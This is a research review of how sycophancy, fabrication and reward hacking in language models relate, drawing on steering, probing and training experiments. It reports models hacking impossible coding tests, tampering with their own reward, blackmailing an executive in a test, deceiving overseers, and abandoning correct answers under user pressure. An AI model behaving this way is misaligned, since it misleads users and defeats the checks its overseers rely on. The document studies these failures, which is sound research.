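In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. A push along one direction would therefore be almost the same as a push along the other in the early layers, but almost independent of it at layer 25. The praise direction stayed largely separate from both throughout the model.

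Steering gave similar results. The table shows the average change in the targeted behaviour, followed by the largest average change in either of the other two, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

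The separation between the two kinds of agreement is less certain than it appears in the table. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering toward agreement in general could therefore have raised only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already near its maximum. Similarly, steering against agreement in general could have lowered only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

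A harder test on common misconceptions left more room for steering to change the model's behaviour. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3 30B's responses agreed with misinformation from the user, and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the more affected of the other two behaviours. When steering towards genuine agreement, the equivalent ratio was 2.9. In longer conversations built around a false assumption, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the two had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation. The directions are therefore partly separable in realistic settings, but less cleanly than in the arithmetic tests.

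The two kinds of agreement also differ by definition in whether the claim is true. The later layers could be combining one general agreement signal, already present in the early layers, with a separate signal for truth. The directions would then diverge even without a special mechanism for sycophancy. The model's activations would also still distinguish true claims from false ones when it agrees with both, which would be evidence against ignorance as the cause of sycophancy.

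The evidence for a separate mechanism is stronger for praise, because its direction had little in common with the directions for either form of agreement in any layer. But the experiments used explicit praise, such as "You are fantastic", and the team had no realistic benchmark for subtler flattery.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were one thing. A direction calculated from a mixture of examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so steering along it changes all of those behaviours. The same could be true of H-neurons, whose broad effect on compliance could come from several separate mechanisms. None of these experiments tested fabrication, so they can't show whether it is separate from sycophancy.

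### Are the three modes a product of the prompts?

Jain and colleagues proposed three modes of sycophancy, based on human personality traits: agreement out of warmth, agreement to win approval and agreement to avoid conflict. They gave Gemma 2 9B a set of situations, each under four system prompts, one for each mode and one neutral. They then subtracted the activations for the neutral prompt from those for each mode, which removed most of what the situation contributed.

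The modes might separate perfectly in the model's activations only because these prompts differ. A model prompted to be warm will have different activations from one prompted to avoid conflict, even if both later agree with the user in the same way. Subtracting the neutral condition does not remove this difference.

The team therefore ran a second test without the persona prompts, in which social pressure alone was meant to produce each mode. A probe still identified the mode 96.7% of the time at layer 18. But the situations also differed in wording, and the team acknowledges that the probe may be detecting regularities in the text. Transfer between the two tests is better evidence, because the persona prompts and the situations use different text. Transfer was poor at first, but after the team corrected for a constant shift caused by the prompts, accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22, compared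 with about 33% for random guessing among three modes. Some of what the probe detects is therefore common to both tests, but it could be a shared theme, such as warmth or conflict, rather than a way of giving in.

A more decisive test would keep the prompts the same and compare responses in which the model gave in with responses in which it did not. If the probe identified the mode equally well in both, it would be detecting features of the prompt rather than the cause of the agreement.

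The interventions provide less support for separate mechanisms than the probes do. Adding a mode's directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. But removing them from a run in that mode had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer's activations. The modes also share one dominant direction and rely mostly on the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads the team examined, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two modes, but none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance.

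These results suggest a common core of agreement with variations that depend on the situation. They come from a single model and do not show that steering can turn one mode into another.

### Steering with emotion vectors

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that includes reward hacking. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns common in neutral text. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with the concept of that emotion. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

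The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In prompts where a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the wording stayed the same.

The team studied reward hacking with programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The test lists all shared a mathematical property, so the model could pass with a shortcut that failed on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered the shortcut, and subsided once the tests passed.

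Steering showed that this was more than a correlation. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking and steering towards "calm" reduced it. The summary's text gives no rates for these effects. In a different test, an early version of the model blackmailed a company executive in 22% of runs before steering. Steering towards "desperate" raised that rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Steering towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning remained composed, so someone reading it might not have noticed the change.

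Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also influence sycophancy. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* reports that activating the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors led the model to agree with inaccurate claims. Steering towards "calm" therefore reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy.

This is hard to explain if a single drive produces both failures. Suppose that steering changes the strength of the shared drive by D. Then

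change in reward hacking = a × D + r

change in sycophancy = b × D + s

where a and b are positive, and r and s are any effects that bypass the shared drive. If steering worked only through the drive, r and s would be zero and both failures would rise or fall together. Opposite changes mean that at least one failure also responds to something else.

These results do not rule out a shared drive altogether. For example, steering towards "calm" might weaken a shared drive enough to reduce each failure by 5 percentage points, but also make the model less inclined to contradict people, which would add 12 points to sycophancy. Reward hacking would then fall by 5 points and sycophancy would rise by 7, even though both shared a cause.

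The way researchers measure the behaviours might also contribute. *The Geometry of Yes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that suppressing the positive emotion vectors reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. Steering may therefore change the warmth of the responses as well as how readily the model defers to false claims. The tests also involve different situations, since the reward hacking test uses an impossible programming task and the sycophancy test uses a user with a mistaken belief. A stronger comparison would measure both failures in the same task, for instance by having a user insist that a faulty program is correct. It could also test for fabrication, which these steering results do not cover.

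### When a sycophancy direction appears

Anthropic found that Claude's emotion vectors came from pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word, and that later training changed how active they were. The same seems to be true of sycophancy. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 checkpoints, or saved versions, from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model to write about a sycophantic character and about one with the opposite trait, then took the difference between the average activations for the two.

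A usable sycophancy direction existed after 0.22% of pretraining. It may have formed earlier, since the method works only once the model can write coherent text. Directions from such early checkpoints could steer the finished assistant, although they continued to change during pretraining. Across the study's four traits, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Preference training did not create the sycophancy direction, and it made the direction less effective for steering. In a second model, Apertus 8B, the direction was present in the earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining.

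A model can have a direction for sycophancy without being sycophantic when it answers questions. Human text includes flatterers, and representing them helps any model trained on that text predict what they will say.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured sycophantic behaviour in 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They gave each model a short moral story and a prewritten verdict presented as the assistant's own, then measured how much more often the model dropped that verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until training on demonstrations, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. Both models had a sycophancy direction long before this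 increase.

Later training also determined which verdicts a model would abandon under pressure. Huang and Cai predicted these from related checkpoints, after accounting for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own checkpoint after preference training reduced the remaining prediction error by 85%. Using a model with the same base but different later training reduced it by only 19%. Adding internal activations improved some predictions, but the model's own training history remained the best predictor. Models can inherit the same general direction and still give in on different questions.

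*Don't Blame The Preferences* used a sycophancy direction to examine the training data. The researchers extracted the direction from pairs of answers to opinion questions, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing, and tested it by steering. Strong steering toward sycophancy raised a judge's sycophancy ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3, the rating rose only from 27 to 28, though steering the opposite way lowered it to 16.

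They then measured how far each training example moved the activations along this direction. Demonstrations and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3, while demonstrations scored higher in Tülu 3 and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model were all demonstrations. The researchers conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy from demonstrations.

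This evidence is suggestive, because a high score does not show that an example made the model more sycophantic. Many of the highest-scoring examples contained named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. The results also do not rule out preference training as a cause. In all three model families, the preferred responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the preference data did favour this direction.

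## Whether changing one failure changes the others

Researchers can test whether two failures are connected by changing one and measuring the other. If teaching a model to cheat on coding tests also makes it flatter users, the two failures may come from a shared disposition, or the model may have learned something general about what graders reward. If flattery stays the same, the failures probably have separate causes, provided the experiment was large enough to detect a change. If one rises as the other falls, training may involve a trade-off between them. These experiments also need a control for general damage to the model, because careless training can make several failures worse at once.

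Few researchers test whether changing one of these failures changes the others. Phan (2026), in *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models*, observes that research on sycophancy, fabrication and reward hacking rarely overlaps, and even the most relevant experiments measure at most two of the three.

### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on a sequence of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the grader. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and in the last one the model could alter its own reward. According to Wang and colleagues, success on the easier tasks made later exploitation more likely, and in rare cases the model tampered with its reward without any training on that task. Retraining the model to stop gaming the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

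This is the most direct evidence linking sycophancy to serious reward hacking. The retraining result suggests that the link is partial, although retraining may have suppressed the early behaviour only in situations like the early tasks. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of flattery, because the model practised several kinds of gaming before the last task. Training one model on flattery alone and another on the remaining tasks would show which mattered.

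Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on demonstrations of low-stakes hacks. The models then hacked in new environments and, in some cases, misbehaved in ways unrelated to the demonstrations. They learned by imitation, so neither effect required a reward for hacking.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied hacking that models learned through reinforcement learning in coding environments like those used to train commercial models. Wang and colleagues report that this hacking was associated with later deception of overseers, cooperation with malicious goals and sabotage. When the system prompt during training described hacking as acceptable, models still learned to hack but did not develop the broader misconduct.

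### Why the framing matters

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the framing effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, using a system prompt that hinted at ways around the tests. As a control, they trained other copies on a version of the environment without the loopholes. They averaged ten measures of misconduct into a score.

By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time. Without a special framing in the prompt, their misconduct scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs. When the prompt presented hacking as aligned behaviour, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from this framing in the models it tested.

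The framing effect suggests that the spread from hacking to broader misconduct depends on what the model has learned to associate with hacking. If the two were simply outputs of one mechanism, changing the description of the hack should make little difference.

Two further experiments tested whether training on documents could change these associations in advance. In one, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, its misconduct scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents.

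In the other, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Learning to hack did not noticeably change an ordinary model's moral reasoning, but a model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to hack.

Training text alone can link reward hacking to an unrelated trait. If training a model to hack made it more sycophantic, this might be because its training text associates cheating with flattery. One could test this by first training the model on documents that describe reward hackers as blunt people who readily contradict others. If learning to hack then made the model less sycophantic, whether hacking raises or lowers sycophancy would depend on learned associations rather than on a fixed common mechanism.

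These experiments leave fabrication largely unexamined. Wang and colleagues do not report whether models invented facts in the Denison, Taylor and MacDiarmid experiments. Jose and Stastny scored neither sycophancy nor fabrication. One of their tests gave the model a chance to invent wrongdoing by a colleague, but that measures willingness to deceive, not a tendency to answer without enough information. A simple way to fill the gap would be to ask the same trained models about obscure facts and object to some of their correct answers.

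### Less hacking, more sycophancy

Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related inputs, usually without telling it which response is correct. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether this training affects different failures in the same way. They fine-tuned separate copies of open models to show particular failures, then applied seven consistency methods.

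To produce sycophancy, the researchers trained models on conversations about mathematics in which the user's answer was always correct and the assistant confirmed it. They then tested whether the models also confirmed wrong answers. The reward-hacking models learned tricks such as writing code that recognises the test cases.

Two of the methods pair a neutral prompt with a version containing a misleading cue, such as the user's wrong answer. One trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trains it to have similar internal activations on both. The table gives the average change in each failure over 20 runs, in percentage points.

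| Failure | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misconduct | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Matching activations reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but reduced sycophancy in only two. Matching answers reduced sycophancy in seven of 20 runs, so the evidence that matching answers generally makes sycophancy worse is weaker than it is for matching activations.

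Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviors and weakens variable ones. Sycophantic responses followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. The training responses generated by two sizes of Llama differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic models also often gave sycophantic answers to the neutral prompts, so training them to match those answers reinforced the sycophancy.

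A control experiment by Africa and Mani helps explain the opposite effects. They trained models on the model's own single answer to each prompt, with no scoring or revision. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by only 0.7. When the models revised their answers before training on them, sycophancy rose by 7.8 points, so the increase seems to come from the revision step. Retraining on a model's own answers can therefore reduce reward hacking without increasing sycophancy, which is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between the two.

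Another limitation is that Africa and Mani induced the failures in separate models, so they did not show that a single model becomes more sycophantic as it hacks less. The result also depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to the assistants people use.

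Africa and Mani also trained models on answers selected by a public reward model. Hacking again fell and sycophancy rose. This fits the earlier evidence that some reward models favour agreement.

### Training for warmth

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a more direct intervention on how models treat users. The researchers rewrote assistant replies from public conversations in a warmer style, trying to preserve their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on factual questions, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

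Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points when the prompt contained only the question. The increase was 4.9 points for trivia and 8.6 for medical questions. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Most of that gap would probably have appeared without the false belief, since the gap was about 7 points in related comparisons on questions with neither beliefs nor emotions. That leaves roughly 4 points for additional deference to the user.

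The controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. Warm models performed about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates then changed by between −13 and +3 points, depending on the model and test.

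A single change in style increased both factual errors and sycophancy. The researchers propose that warm language in human text often accompanies accommodating behaviour, such as not contradicting people, and that training for one strengthens the other. This explanation resembles Jose and Stastny's account of how reward hacking leads to other misconduct.

The experiment provides less evidence about fabrication. The researchers counted wrong answers, which include repeated misconceptions as well as guesses, and did not test whether the details changed between attempts. They also used demonstrations instead of a preference reward, so the experiment did not test reward hacking.

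*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also tested two models with system prompts that asked them to be warm. Errors rose less consistently than after fine-tuning. When the question included a false belief, they rose by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and up to 12 points for Llama 70B. Warmth can therefore affect accuracy without any change to the model's training.

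### Instructing models to be accurate

*FIGS* tested the relationship in the other direction by telling models to put accuracy first. In each test, a simulated user sent five messages, adapting to the assistant's replies. A judge model scored sycophancy and coldness separately. Coldness meant ignoring or distorting what the user had shared about their feelings or circumstances, or overriding their choices. A model could therefore acknowledge a user's distress without being scored as more sycophantic.

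The team tested eight models on 390 sycophancy scenarios and 110 coldness scenarios. The factual prompt reduced sycophancy in every model, by 24.3 to 57.0 percentage points. Coldness rose in every model, and the increase was statistically significant in five.

For four models, the team tried a balanced prompt that kept the factual rules and added guidance on responding to what the user had disclosed. The results for two of them, as percentages of conversations that failed, were:

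| Model and failure | Ordinary prompt | Factual prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4 | 7.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, coldness | 5.5 | 41.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, coldness | 0.9 | 15.5 | 0.9 or less |

The balanced prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models without making them colder. Most of the apparent trade-off therefore came from asking for accuracy without asking for appropriate warmth. Some of it remained, because the factual prompt produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy than the balanced one.

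The team wrote the balanced prompt with its own scoring rules in mind, so the prompt may work less well elsewhere. In a smaller test, a short accuracy prompt that explicitly permitted warmth still increased coldness in two of four models. FIGS did not measure whether the factual prompt reduced invented facts or reward hacking, so the trade-off it reports concerns only sycophancy and tone.

### Models that fabricate less but give in more

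Researchers can compare existing models without training new ones, but they cannot hold other differences between the models fixed. In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) compared six models that answer questions about medical images, using 1,151 questions from three datasets. Each model had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

To estimate each model's tendency to fabricate, they gave it a lightly blurred and a heavily blurred version of the same image. They combined its next-token scores for the two versions to emphasise the information lost in the heavier blur, then calculated the entropy. High entropy means the model remains uncertain even with the clearer image, which they interpret as a tendency to hallucinate.

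They measured sycophancy by telling the model that a senior radiologist, a panel of radiologists or a medical guideline contradicted its correct answer. The score is

sycophancy = average of c × g

where c is the model's confidence in its original answer, and g is 1 if it gives in and 0 if it does not. Abandoning an answer with 90% confidence therefore counts twice as much as abandoning one with 45% confidence.

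Models with lower hallucination scores tended to have higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of −0.53. On the radiology dataset VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL had the lowest hallucination score, 0.309, and gave in to all three forms of pressure. IDEFICS2 had a higher hallucination score, 0.711, but kept its correct answers 30.3% of the time, averaged over the three forms.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because its 18 points come from six models measured on three datasets, so they are not independent. When Aranya and Desai averaged each model's results, the correlation was −0.49 and not statistically significant. With six models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.89 in size to reach the usual 5% threshold.

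The sycophancy score may also create part of the relationship, because it is weighted by confidence. On VQA-RAD, LLaVA-1.5 kept its correct answers 0.6% of the time on the same average and Qwen3-VL never did. Yet LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.751 for sycophancy and Qwen3-VL scored 0.915, chiefly because Qwen3-VL was more confident. Confident models also tend to have lower entropy, which lowers their hallucination score. With the unweighted rate of giving in, the correlation across the same 18 published points shrinks to about −0.34. LLaVA-1.5 also contradicts the supposed trade-off, since it had the highest hallucination score on VQA-RAD and almost always gave in.

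Aranya and Desai suggest that stronger training to follow instructions might make models both more accurate and more obedient. This is plausible, but the six models differ in architecture, data and training method, and the comparison did not vary any of these separately.

### The same model with and without evidence

Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, tested a single model on 60 questions from Italian medical examinations, which removed differences between models. They presented each question once with its diagnostic image and once with a blank image of the same size. If a lack of evidence made the model more likely to give in, it should have abandoned more answers when the image was blank.

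The model did not clearly change its answers more often without the image. When simply asked to reconsider, it changed 62.5% of its answers with the image and 51.8% without it. When the user claimed that three specialists agreed on another answer, it changed 94.4% with the image and 98.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant in a paired test. The second comparison also could not have shown a large increase, because the model already changed 94.4% of its answers with the image.

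These results do not show that fabrication and sycophancy are independent in general. The model answered 38 of the questions correctly both with and without the image, so the written case often contained enough information. An answer based on the text is not a fabrication unless the model also claims to have seen something in the blank image. Only four questions clearly required the image, which is too few to draw a separate conclusion about them.

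The experiment also shows how pressure can lead to fabrication. With a blank image, the model noted the problem on 35 of the 60 questions but still gave a confident answer to 29 of them. It declined to answer four questions in one run and six in another, and it abandoned every refusal under pressure. An assistant that correctly says it lacks evidence may therefore supply a diagnosis after the user objects. In this case sycophancy leads to fabrication, which can happen even if the two have no common cause.

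### Scores without visual evidence

Some research uses "sycophancy" for behaviour closer to fabrication. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) asked six small vision models to rate how well 173,810 generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. They counted a rating as sycophantic if it was high but the model's explanation included little of the relevant visual detail, even though the user had expressed no opinion.

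They measured the mismatch as

bluffing coefficient = S − R⁺ + R⁻

where S is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, R⁺ is the weighted share of described features that the explanation confirms, and R⁻ is the share it reports as missing. If a model rates a portrait 0.8, confirms 25% of the features and reports 10% as missing, its bluffing coefficient is 0.65. A model that sees more than it mentions would also score badly, so the measure does not prove that a rating had no basis.

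Larger models gave fewer unsupported high ratings. The rate was 22.3% for LFM2-VL, which has 450 million parameters, and 6.0% for LLaVA-1.6, which has 7 billion. The correlation between the rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.96, but this depends heavily on LFM2-VL, which is much smaller than the other five models. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.71.

The models also come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. Phi-3.5-Vision and Gemma 3 have about 4 billion parameters each, but Phi gave low ratings with supporting criticism in 18.7% of cases and Gemma in 1.1%. SycoPhantasy suggests that unsupported judgements become less common as small models get larger, but it cannot confirm or refute Aranya and Desai's finding about giving in to users.

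### Ability as a hidden cause

A more capable model has fewer gaps in its knowledge to fill with guesses and can check more of what users tell it. Fabrication and sycophancy may therefore both decline as ability improves, even if neither affects the other. The false-theorem experiment by Petrov and colleagues fits this explanation, since models that were better at mathematics generally accepted fewer false statements.

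One way to adjust for ability is a partial correlation. If S is sycophancy, F is fabrication and A is ability, then

r(S, F given A) = [r(S, F) − r(S, A) × r(F, A)] / √[(1 − r(S, A)²)(1 − r(F, A)²)]

If sycophancy and fabrication each have a correlation of −0.7 with ability, they will have a correlation of 0.49 with each other even if nothing else connects them. If their observed correlation were instead zero, the correlation after adjusting for ability would be about −0.96. Two failures that appear independent can therefore be strongly inversely related among equally capable models. However, the adjustment is unreliable with only a few models, and it works only if the ability test measures the skills relevant to these failures.

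In reasoning models, reward hacking may change differently from sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that two models stopped adopting users' wrong answers to reasoning questions when they used their highest reasoning settings. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more sensitive to graders' preferences as its reinforcement learning continued. More reasoning could help a model both reject a user's false claim and find a flaw in a test. But these results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that any one model became less sycophantic as its hacking got worse.

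Comparisons between successive models from the same company have similar problems. A newer model is usually more capable, and its developer may have changed the data, the rewards and the tests at the same time. A model can also appear to have solved a problem on one test but not on another. GPT-6 Astra did not claim any false proofs on BrokenArXiv, but it was sycophantic in more than a quarter of the FIGS conversations under the ordinary prompt.

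A fair comparison would give both versions of a model the same three tests: objections to answers they reliably know, questions about facts they don't know, and programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. If their training differed in only one reward, the results would also show which failures that reward affects.

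## Theories that treat the three as one failure

Four recent theories explain sycophancy, fabrication and reward hacking, or at least two of them, as a single failure. The common element they propose is how a model generates text, what it has learned about approval, its disregard for truth, or the effect on the reader.

### Uncertainty collapse

Phan, an independent researcher, proposed in an April 2026 preprint that all three failures start from uncertainty. A language model has to produce a next token at every step, even when no confident continuation is justified. According to Phan, preference training penalises uncertain text, so the model produces whichever kind of confident text is most readily available. In this account, the model agrees when a user has stated an opinion, invents a fact when it lacks one, and produces a hack when a task has no honest solution.

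Each token then becomes part of the text that the model continues. Suppose an answer to the migraine request begins "The study was published in 2019 and found". Before writing those words, the model could still have said that it knew of no such study, but now that continuation is unlikely. Early errors tend to produce more errors, which researchers already called the snowball effect. Phan adds that preference training makes the process hard to reverse. In a 2019 experiment that Phan cites, language models sometimes recovered after an early error. A model that has learned to avoid uncertain text would be less likely to recover, because recovering means becoming uncertain again.

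Under this theory, one answer can also combine several failures. An agent that hacks a test may then describe its work in a confident false summary worded to please the user. Such summaries resemble the false reports of work that Greenblatt described.

### Certain wording, uncertain content

Phan proposes that researchers could recognise uncertainty collapse by comparing semantic entropy, which requires many answers to the same question, with token entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token at one position in one answer:

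H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

where p(w) is the probability of token w. Phan predicts that token entropy rises just before a fabrication and then drops sharply, while semantic entropy stays high.

Suppose a model asked for the chemist's birthday gives 3 May a probability of 50%, 15 June 30% and 1 January 20%. If each date starts with a different token, token entropy is 1.03 just before the date. Once the model has written "3", the word "May" is almost certain and token entropy falls close to zero. Semantic entropy is still 1.03, because another attempt may produce 15 June.

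Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic, whatever the cause of the fabrication. Averaged over many answers,

sum of token entropies = entropy of complete answers ≥ semantic entropy

Answers that vary in meaning must contain some uncertain tokens, and in any coherent text the words after a choice are easier to predict. A model that makes up a name for a character in a story would show the same rise and drop in uncertainty, and its answers would vary in the same way. The pattern is a sign of an arbitrary choice, which is a fabrication only if the model presents it as fact. Phan acknowledges that a qualified answer can produce a similar pattern, and suggests checking whether the alternative answers are different assessments of the same evidence or unrelated inventions.

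Phan describes the gap between the two entropies as the signature of all three failures, but also expects sycophantic answers to be consistent.

| Answer | Token entropy once the model has committed | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Well-supported answer | Low | Low |
| Invention that varies between attempts | Low | High |
| Sycophantic agreement | Low | Often low |
| Error learned from training text | Low | Low |

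The proposed signature therefore fits only fabrications that vary. This weakens the case for a single failure, but it gives researchers a way to tell sycophancy from fabrication. They could ask a model the same question many times, both with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. If the answers vary without the opinion and consistently match it when it is included, the opinion has filled a gap in the model's knowledge. If the answers are consistently right without the opinion and consistently wrong with it, the model is deferring to the user.

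The MUSE experiments found that models often switched answers even after giving the same answer every time, which uncertainty about the fact cannot easily explain. Phan's theory could explain this if contradicting a user also creates uncertainty, but "uncertainty" would then cover a missing fact, a social conflict and an impossible task, and almost any situation that leads to a failure could count as uncertain. The theory avoids this circularity only if researchers measure uncertainty separately from the failure. Phan offers such a test. If token entropy is low throughout sycophantic answers, with no rise before the model agrees, the proposed mechanism is not operating.

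### Three rival explanations

Phan compares uncertainty collapse with three simpler accounts. In one, preference training makes models overconfident, and each failure is a separate result. Models with more preference training should then have more of all three failures, but reducing one failure should not increase another. Phan argues that such trade-offs occur, citing Anthropic's steering experiments, in which "calm" steering cut reward hacking from about 65% to about 10% and increased sycophancy. However, steering could have these opposite effects even if the two failures had unrelated mechanisms. Phan's other example, Aranya and Desai's comparison of medical models, is even weaker evidence because it covers only six models.

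The failures could also have separate mechanisms that overlap inside the model. Phan argues that overlap would cause haphazard side effects, not the orderly progression from flattery to reward tampering that Denison and colleagues observed, but separate mechanisms can influence each other in a consistent direction. A model rewarded for flattery might learn that pleasing the grader earns reward and apply that lesson to tampering, without ever being uncertain.

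The snowball effect might also be enough without any contribution from later training. If so, base models and post-trained models should show the same entropy pattern on questions they can't answer. Phan cites Leng and colleagues' finding that preference-trained models are more overconfident than models trained only on demonstrations, but notes that this finding does not test the entropy pattern.

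### How uncertainty collapse fares against the evidence

Phan makes twelve predictions, says what result would refute each main one, and states that the core predictions are untested. Two are especially useful for distinguishing the theory from its rivals. Starting a model's answer with "I am uncertain about this, but" should keep token entropy higher and reduce fabrication, although the phrase might also work by prompting the model to be careful. If a model starts an answer by agreeing with a false claim, it should be more likely to invent facts later in the same answer.

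Some existing results fit the theory without testing its mechanism. Phan predicts that failures will concentrate on questions just beyond a model's ability, and cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on sycophancy in science questions. Models that scored above about 65% on a graduate-level test resisted pressure fairly well, while resistance in weaker models fell below 10%. But the stronger models may have resisted because they knew more of the answers. In another study that Phan cites, models in a debate were told that their odds of winning were 50%, but their stated confidence still rose to 57.1%. This is consistent with self-reinforcing commitment, but the study measured stated confidence, not token entropy.

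The timing of the failures is a problem for the theory. Phan attributes much of the pressure towards confident text to preference rewards, but Naboulsi traced most of the rise in invented citations to the earlier stage of training on demonstrations, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* did the same for sycophancy.

Phan also argues that current training gives models no stable way to express honest uncertainty. Some recent models often express it, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with biomedical references and GPT-6 Astra did with false theorems. These results don't refute the proposed mechanism, but they show that training can make honest admissions common.

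The theory covers only part of reward hacking. A model can pad an answer because graders prefer long ones, or take an easy shortcut when an honest solution is available, without being uncertain.

### A faulty belief about what earns approval

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, explain sycophancy and fabrication with a model from economics. They treat an assistant as an agent that seeks approval but has an oversimplified idea of how to get it. In the sycophancy version, a user makes a mistake and the agent either agrees or corrects it. Agreement earns approval with probability p_S and an honest correction with probability p_H. The agent, however, represents both chances with a single number, θ:

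believed chance of approval for agreeing = θ

believed chance of approval for correcting = 1 − θ

The agent can believe that agreement pays or that honesty pays, but not that both usually do. It adopts the value of θ that best fits its experience,

θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

where π is the share of its answers that agree. If θ is above 0.5, it chooses to agree.

Suppose users approve of honest answers 80% of the time and agreeable answers 60% of the time. An agent with correct beliefs would be honest. In Xu and colleagues' model, an agent that always agrees gets approval 60% of the time, so it sets θ to 0.6, concludes that honesty would succeed only 40% of the time and keeps agreeing. If the same agent had started out honest, it would have set θ to 0.2 and stayed honest. The tipping point is at θ = 0.5, which the agent reaches when it agrees 75% of the time.

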